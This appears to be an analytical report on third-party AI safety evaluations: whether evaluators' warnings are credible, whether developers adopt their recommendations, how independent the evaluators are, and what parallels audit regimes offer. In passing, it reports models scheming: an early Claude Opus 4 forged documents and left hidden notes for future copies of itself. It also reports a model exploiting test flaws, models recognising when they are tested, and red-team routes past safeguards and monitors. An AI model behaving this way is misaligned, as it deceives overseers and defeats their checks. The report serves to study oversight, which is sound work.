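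The evaluator can still give the developer credible information by using two vague words. It says "low" if the risk is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The developer responds with precautions equal to the average risk in each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". At a risk of exactly 30, the evaluator wants precautions of 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the words. The developer can believe either word because the evaluator does better by saying "low" when the risk is below 30 and "high" when it is above.

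But a risk of 35 and a risk of 95 now get the same word and the same response, so the developer overreacts to the first and badly underreacts to the second. If the evaluator wanted only 2 extra points of caution, it could use as many as five grades. If it wanted 25 or more, the developer could learn nothing from any message. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full revelation is possible when interests coincide, and talk conveys nothing useful when they are completely opposed.

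The example may understate evaluators' influence, because it assumes that lying carries no penalty and that nobody can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this case as one end of a continuum, with theories of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. An evaluator who wants a developer to take a severe warning seriously should therefore offer evidence that the developer can check.

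### What makes a warning believable

The developer does not have to trust the evaluator's judgement if the test is reproducible. If 30 of 200 harmful requests get past a filter, the developer can send the same requests and count how many get through. The evaluator should keep some requests back for the retest, in case the developer trains the filter on the ones it has seen.

Even if every result is reproducible, an evaluator could run 40 tests and report only the three worst. Fixing the claims in advance makes this harder. The two sides might agree before testing that a failure rate above 5% means the filter is not ready. The evaluator then can't switch to a more alarming measure, nor can the developer decide that 15% is acceptable after seeing the result. Apollo and OpenAI have fixed the four claims that Apollo will assess, but their published descriptions do not give a numerical pass mark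 for any of them.

The evaluator also has to describe its setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, what tools and budget the model had, and how they checked that the result was valid. OpenAI has an interest in holding critics to a high standard, but these requests are reasonable. In one set of cybersecurity tests by UK AISI, letting the model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%. If the evaluator doesn't report the budget, a developer could dismiss an alarming result as unrealistic, and a reader could mistake a reassuring one for the limit of what the model can do.

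An evaluator can also earn trust by correcting itself. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI reports that excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An organisation that only wanted to raise the alarm would have had little reason to look for that mistake.

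Weak methods have the opposite effect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the AI tools his team used for analysis often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him to argue that the study was incomplete. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Greenblatt was describing his own team's work. His frankness should increase readers' trust in the team's honesty, but it should also make them less confident in any conclusion that nobody checked by hand.

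Evidence that convinces a developer may never reach anyone else. After the July and August exercise, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, according to CNA, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions.

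## Do developers carry out what outside evaluators recommend?

In public cases, developers usually carry out some of what outside evaluators recommend. Nearly all the changes that an outsider has confirmed were to tests and documents. For most repairs to safeguards, the only public evidence is the developer's own statement. Only one published case involves advice not to deploy a model.

Each recommendation gets one of five codes, based on the developer's response. It is *adopted* if the developer did what the evaluator asked and someone outside could see the result, *partly adopted* if the developer did some of it, and *declined with reasons* if the developer refused and explained why. It is *unanswered* if the developer has not yet replied to it, and *unverified* if the developer says it acted but the public cannot tell whether the fix works.

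### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, includes Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of the model, either inside Anthropic or outside. Apollo had tested that version for scheming, and gave this advice because of how often the model deceived when deception would help it reach a goal. The model had forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo used deliberately extreme scenarios and thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

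Anthropic released a later version of the model. The company blamed much of the behaviour on a fault it already knew about, which made early versions too ready to obey harmful instructions, and said it had since largely corrected the fault. Apollo did not think the fault explained all the deception. The system card included Apollo's results for the early version only, so customers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the released version.

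"Unverified" is the fairer code for Anthropic's response to the advice, because the card contains no retest by Apollo of the model Anthropic was going to sell. Anthropic could claim to have followed the advice, since it never sold the version Apollo had tested, but the advice was useful only as a warning about the model it was going to sell.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an outside review that began on 20 August, three months after the model's release. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo about the early version. It also gave METR evidence about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions and about how Anthropic had responded. METR concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the released model was low. This is reassuring, but METR was mostly judging Anthropic's written case rather than rerunning Apollo's tests.

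### Faults that government testers found

Government testers prompted some of the quickest fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US body, had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI said it responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its filters.

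Anthropic published a similar account the same month. Testers from the two institutes had found several ways past its safeguards, including one that worked for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said this attack led it to redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

A security hole is easy to act on because nobody at the company is likely to argue for leaving it open, and the repair rarely delays a product. Both accounts came from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success, so the fixes count here as unverified.

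### METR's recommendations on gpt-oss

The gpt-oss case is the best documented, because both OpenAI and METR published a tally of the recommendations. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss could train it further, so before the release OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted to find out whether the model would reach the High threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, and it asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method.

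METR (2025) reports that OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the experiments, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited recommendations about mitigations, but the final version did not. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. It later compared them with the paper OpenAI published on the experiments.

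| Kind of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to perform at its best | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further tests and benchmarks | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Information for reviewers | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations, one more than METR did, probably because it included the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classed as partly addressed. By either count, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations.

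Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance and retested all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. Elsewhere, it stated what it assumed about an attacker's computing power, skill and data, and separated cases where the model had refused to answer from those where it was unable to.

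OpenAI fully adopted every urgent recommendation except the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. Such criteria would have let outsiders judge whether a model had reached that level. OpenAI answered that it used a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

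OpenAI published its reasons for declining three recommendations in the gpt-oss model card (a system card under another name), which combines the advice of all the outside reviewers:

- *Run every test many times and keep the best attempt.* OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- *Leave ProtocolQA out of the criteria,* because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and said that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
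- *Estimate how far the open model could fill in for closed models when they refuse to answer.* OpenAI's closed models had hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions used in its tests, so it expected to learn little.

These are respectable reasons. The second also shows why a developer shouldn't aim to adopt every recommendation, since one reviewer wanted to drop the test that METR thought especially important. But OpenAI turned down at least eight of METR's recommendations, and it published reasons for rejecting only three from all its reviewers. METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for the others, but the public can't judge at least five of the refusals because those reasons weren't published.

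METR wrote about this under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI did ask it to remove one passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. The passage was about the criteria for High, the subject of the urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

### Did Anthropic's next risk report answer the last review?

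METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can follow an objection from one report to the next. METR grades its objections: a minor issue is very unlikely to affect a report's conclusion, a significant issue makes part of the argument meaningfully uncertain, and a critical issue would lead METR to reject the conclusion. METR did not call any issue critical in the reviews it published up to May 2026, so the record does not include a case in which it told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous and Anthropic had to decide how to respond.

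Anthropic makes most of its revisions during a review, while its own report is still a draft. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone.

One of METR's questions in that review led Anthropic to find a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained the models. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

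METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid this kind of pressure where it could, and found the company's suggested steps promising. Those steps may have fallen short. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading "Quite a Lot", as thezvi put it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through a similar process in early 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR published a review of each draft so that readers could see the difference. It recommends reading the review of the first draft, because that draft is the report as Anthropic originally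 presented it (METR, 2026).

The revisions changed Anthropic's arguments, and they came after the public had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks. For instance, METR had objected that Anthropic relied too much on the idea that a model would learn dangerous goals in reinforcement learning, when it might also learn them earlier in training. A better argument helps readers and may expose a gap in the company's thinking, but it doesn't change the model.

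METR softened some objections for reasons that outsiders cannot examine. It thought the report included too little about Anthropic's scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and downgraded this objection after Anthropic privately sent more results. These showed that the scan had failed for 4% of the tasks and that staff had checked those by hand in a basic way. Anthropic also told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in the other experiments.

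#### The objection that kept coming back

METR's most persistent objection is that Anthropic's alignment tests may be unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested. METR classed this as a significant issue in October 2025 and recommended experiments to study it. In March 2026 it was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, and METR again recommended investigating how often models recognise tests and how their behaviour changes when they do.

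Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This only partly responds to METR, which had asked for experiments to measure the problem.

METR's advice on checking the monitors seems to have fared better. In October 2025 it recommended testing Anthropic's monitoring against models with known faults or against already identified incidents. METR itself stress-tested some of the monitoring the following spring, and the August report has a section on Anthropic's own evaluations of its automated monitoring.

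In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that its conclusions depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report omitted this condition. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and the objection remained unresolved after Anthropic's revisions.

#### The survey of 16 employees

In March 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for using a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous capabilities. The same survey was central to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed next. Anthropic had written that report before it received the criticism, so using the survey again doesn't show that it ignored METR.

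METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the survey's answer options were too coarse on the crucial question, which was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", which meant a probability under 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.

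Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and asked Anthropic to correct the summary. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make the correction. It promised a further review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion.

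METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that its model could not fully automate AI research, replying that a model could still speed up progress dangerously if it carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction. No improvement to the survey could answer this objection. By August, Anthropic's policy covered a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress as well as full automation. This partly addresses the objection, whether or not METR prompted the change.

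METR had better evidence for its next review, including a private version of the August report, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

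Anthropic has not yet said publicly whether it agrees with Cotra, so its response is coded "unanswered" for now. According to ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, its own rules could require an outside review.

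SecureBio has not yet published its second review, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's August chapter on chemical and biological weapons addressed the objections in SecureBio's first review.

### What it takes to verify a fix

METR and Redwood Research stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. When they published their summary on 22 October, they had not checked OpenAI's claim that it had patched its production safeguards. CNA reports that OpenAI said the findings had "helped strengthen safeguards" as it expanded the system.

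OpenAI may well be right, but its statement covers only the production safeguards. The evaluators studied the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already extending it while they worked. A fix for the July system might not protect the parts OpenAI added in August, and those parts could have faults of their own.

More than ten weeks passed between the end of the exercise and the summary, which was probably enough time for a retest. The evaluators could not run one on their own, because they had worked on OpenAI's premises, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI therefore controlled whether anyone outside the company could check its claim.

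A proper check would have four parts:

- *A retest* by someone who did not make the repair. The tester should repeat the original test and also try variations, since a developer can block one attack and leave its close relatives open. In March 2026 METR gave Anthropic similar advice about alignment tests: set some aside and never use them to improve the model.
- *A named owner* at the developer, who has to make the repair and can explain why it is late. Without one, a finding can sit between the team that runs the monitoring and the team that runs the models.
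- *A date* for the repair and another for the retest. "Since patched" could mean the next morning or the day before publication, and the system was exposed in the meantime.
- *A public status*, which need not help an attacker. OpenAI could publish something like "11 weaknesses found, 9 repaired and retested, 2 open until 30 November" without describing any of them. (These numbers are invented.)

The tester also has to check that the safeguard is switched on everywhere it should be. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off in some contractors' chats for 11 months. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A tester who checked only the public product could have found the filters working and missed the gap.

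Even an honest developer's own checks can fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude covered about 141,000 records but missed the fourth incident, which was found only because of METR's inquiry.

### The record in one table

The dates are those of publication, and evaluators made some of the recommendations months earlier.

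| Date | Evaluator | Recommendation or finding | Evaluator's rights | Developer's response | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Apollo | Do not deploy an early Claude Opus 4 | Advice, which Anthropic printed | Unverified: released a later version, which it said it had largely corrected | No retest by Apollo in the system card |
| September 2025 | CAISI | Two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent | Advice | Unverified: fixed within one business day | OpenAI's account |
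| September 2025 | UK AISI | Weak safeguards against biological misuse at OpenAI | Advice | Unverified: several kinds of fix | OpenAI's account |
| September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Ways past Anthropic's safeguards | Advice | Unverified: repairs and a partial redesign | Anthropic's account |
| October 2025 | METR | Six urgent changes to the gpt-oss experiments | Publication with OpenAI's approval | Five adopted, one partly adopted | METR, from OpenAI's paper |
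| October 2025 | METR | Eleven less urgent changes | Publication with OpenAI's approval | Three adopted, eight declined with reasons, not all public | METR |
| October 2025 | METR | Objections to Anthropic's report on Opus 4 | Publication after Anthropic's review | Partly adopted: at least 11 of 23 resolved | METR |
| March 2026 | METR | Objections to the arguments on Opus 4.6 | Publication, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Partly adopted: eight resolved, others remained | METR |
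| March 2026 | METR | Investigate whether models recognise tests | Publication, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Partly adopted: listed as a limitation in August | Anthropic's August report |
| May 2026 | METR | Correct the summary of the staff survey | Publication, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Unverified: METR expected the correction | Nobody at the time of the review |
| October 2026 | METR and Redwood | Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only; no right to disclose redactions | Unverified: production safeguards patched | OpenAI's account |
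| November 2026 | METR | July models may have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold | Publication, with redactions that METR could disclose | Unanswered: analysis promised | Not applicable |

METR confirmed most of the adopted changes by reading a revised document, which it could do without access to the system. Confirming that a safeguard has been repaired requires that access, which may explain why the codes are divided as they are.

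### Are cheap fixes adopted more often than delays?

Developers are presumably more willing to add a graph than to accept a month's delay. The public record is consistent with this but is only weak evidence for it.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI adopted 5 of the 7 recommendations about getting the best performance from the model and 2 of the 6 that asked for further tests. The further tests probably meant more work, so OpenAI seems to have preferred the easier recommendations, but the numbers are tiny. If it had picked 7 of those 13 recommendations at random, there would have been a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in five.

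METR's own priorities better predict which recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI adopted 5 of the 6 urgent ones and only 3 of the other 11. A random selection of 8 of the 17 would include at least 5 urgent ones only about 4% of the time. An evaluator may therefore get more done by saying clearly which few changes matter most. But this is a single case, and METR may have prioritized changes it knew OpenAI could make in 14 business days.

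Anthropic's risk reports also suggest that the effort a recommendation requires affects whether it is carried out. The company revised its arguments on Opus 4.6 within six days of seeing METR's draft. But five months after METR first requested experiments on whether models recognise tests, the request was still open. Those experiments would take researchers' time and might produce an unwelcome answer. However, Anthropic says it redesigned part of its safeguards because of what government testers found, which must have taken considerable work.

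Apollo's is the only known case of an evaluator recommending a delay or restriction, and one case cannot show how often developers follow such recommendations. Evaluators have seldom been able to recommend a delay. OpenAI's guidelines for gpt-oss did not allow for such a recommendation, and METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 came out after the model's release. Evaluators may also have recommended delays privately, and developers may have agreed or refused without anyone else knowing.

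### Why the record gives no general rate

The gpt-oss result does not show that developers in general adopt about half of what outsiders recommend, partly because the known cases are not a fair sample. They come from two companies that invited evaluators in and allowed them to publish. Developers that never invite evaluators are missing from the sample because they have no recommendations to adopt or decline.

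Companies also had some control over which of these accounts were published. OpenAI's sample contract terms require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing, which OpenAI says it uses to check confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026. It kept that power over a short review of its August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to that work before Anthropic announced its more generous terms in October. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

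Nothing suggests that either company used these powers to suppress a damaging review. In the spring, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was working on a review, so if Anthropic had vetoed it, its absence would have been noticeable. But even a mild preference for publishing good news can distort the apparent adoption rate. Suppose developers carry out 50 of every 100 recommendations, and 80% of those become public but only 30% of the rest do. The public would hear of 40 recommendations that were carried out and 15 that weren't, and would put the adoption rate at 73% instead of 50%.

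The recommendations also differ too much in importance to count equally. Apollo's advice not to deploy a model counts as one recommendation, and so does a request for a graph. In a pooled count, the 17 items on gpt-oss would dominate the total.

The hardest question is whether the evaluator made any difference. Anthropic already knew about the fault in the early Claude Opus 4 and would presumably have worked on it without Apollo. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring before METR and Redwood had finished testing it. The clearest evidence of outside influence is Anthropic's correction about the pressure on its models' reasoning in 2025, because the company had already given METR the opposite answer and looked again only when METR asked for details.

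## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Nearly all the evaluators in that record worked with the developer's permission, and most of them probably hoped to be invited back. An evaluator can depend on a developer in four ways: the developer may choose it, pay it, control its future access, or do other business with it. Removing one kind of dependence can leave the others in place.

### Four kinds of dependence

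According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews, which worries experts on evaluation. Choosing the evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators examine the same borderline safeguards, and each independently has a 30% chance of judging them adequate. If one is picked at random, the developer has a 30% chance of a favourable report. If the developer could find out what each would conclude before choosing, its chance would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real developers can't see a report in advance, but they can read an evaluator's earlier reports.

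Developers that can choose among evaluators can also set poor terms for them. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release and got four, NPR reports. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that such work is rushed because the companies have "all the bargaining power".

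Payment is the most familiar way an evaluator depends on a developer. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture's investment may also make it dependent, because it will presumably recover the money only if developers keep hiring it.

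METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for future access. It said that the need for good working relationships affected some of its judgement calls in the 2026 pilot. In another disclosure, reported by NPR, METR said that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' computing power gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. The dependence is unequal because a developer that falls out with METR can invite another evaluator, while METR can study an unreleased Claude model only if Anthropic grants access.

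Accenture is the clearest example of an evaluator with other business at stake. In December 2025 it agreed to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, days after announcing a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore profits from helping companies adopt a model whose safety it will now assess, and an alarming report could hurt its sales. NPR found that Anthropic's and Accenture's press releases about the evaluation work did not mention this conflict. But Accenture has many other clients, and some of them would be angry to learn that it had hidden a serious fault in a product it recommended.

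OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while it was trying to understand its security incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion, according to a summary of that report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. No deal followed, reportedly because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic has owned a small stake in Goodfire since 2025, when it invested $1 million.

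So in November OpenAI brought in Goodfire, an evaluator that it had considered buying and in which a rival held shares. Anyone who might sell a company to OpenAI has a reason to please it, though Goodfire has apparently refused a very large offer. The conflict of interest also matters less than it would for METR or Apollo, because Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers rather than publicly judging their work.

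### Evidence from credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, summarise two 2011 studies that suggest this arrangement biases the ratings.

Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies themselves and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business to lose. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the money at stake. However, clients that bring in more business may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that payment caused the gap.

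Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency thus seems to have had better judgement available than it used with paying clients.

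One attempted remedy was a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. Paying up front prevents an issuer from withholding the fee after an unwelcome rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. An AI developer that pays an evaluator in advance could likewise hire a different one next time.

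### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide stronger evidence, because researchers changed the auditors' incentives and measured the effect. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. An auditor visited three times a year to measure the plant's pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor, often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

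Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted industrial regions. In each region they selected half the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
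- An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of a repeat check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat checks.

The remaining plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agencies made unannounced checks on a random sample of these plants too, which gave the researchers a second reading to compare with the auditors' reports.

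Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the readings from the checks. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) In 29% of cases, the auditor falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. It also raised auditors' readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, enough to close at least half the gap.

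About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants under the new system, relative to the others. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% fall in emissions. All four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network, so this restates their result and doesn't independently confirm it. Gujarat later extended the reforms across the state, and software has assigned the auditors at random since 2015.

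Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the one that gave them less to gain from pleasing the plant. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The old system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. J-PAL notes that auditors also could not do other consultancy work for the plants they audited. False reports were common anyway, and limiting an auditor's term does little good if the plant chooses the next one.

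The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Which parts would work for AI?

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and somebody else could pay the evaluators from it. The flat fee is harder to copy, because the amount of work in an AI evaluation varies far more than the work in three visits to a dye factory. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, and nobody could have set the right fee before knowing how many records they would have to read. The fund could instead pay for agreed staff time and computing power, whatever the result.

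Random assignment would suit standard tests that several organisations can run, such as tests of whether a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. It would suit new research much less well. If Apollo were the only organisation with a method for finding a particular sign of scheming, and another evaluator were assigned, the method wouldn't be used.

Repeat checks could work where the result is a measurement. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and its safeguards so that a second team could rerun the test. But a 20% chance of a check deters an evaluator who completes two assessments a year much less than an auditor who makes many visits. If the checks were independent, an auditor who falsified ten visits would have about an 89% chance of being checked at least once, compared with 36% for an evaluator who falsified two assessments. Because there are so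 few frontier models, a second team would probably need to check part of every important assessment.

Paying for accuracy is the part that would be hardest to copy for AI evaluators. An agency can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but no comparable measurement shows whether an evaluator was right that a model posed a low risk of catastrophe. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, since one would usually not occur even if the risk were 5%. A fund could reward evaluators for results that others can reproduce, but they might then avoid the questions that are hardest to test and perhaps most important.

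More truthful reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator who read them could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. It reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, which would explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. An honest evaluator of an AI model usually reports to the developer or the public, and the developer sets the threshold. Copying Gujarat's payment system without a regulator that has similar powers would probably improve the reports more than the models.

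### The dismissals at OpenAI

Developers can also pressure the employees who deal with evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 September, The Information had published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. He and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt.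 About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement that Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

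The three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
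- Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared, which urged developers to keep models' reasoning visible.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

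Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The design of a model is a valuable secret, and a company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives it away. But OpenAI has not published what the three supposedly shared. Korbak had also argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outside groups away from its intellectual property. This makes retaliation plausible but doesn't show that it happened. OpenAI later signed a new agreement with METR in November, after METR had hired Greenblatt, which counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI wanted to be rid of METR.

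Other employees can't see the evidence either, so the dismissals may frighten them even if OpenAI had a good reason. A practical remedy would be for OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, as the researchers ask in their letter, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Written rules would also protect OpenAI's secrets, because a breach would be easier to prove.

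### Legal protection

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI could break such a promise more easily than it could break a law, and it has already said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

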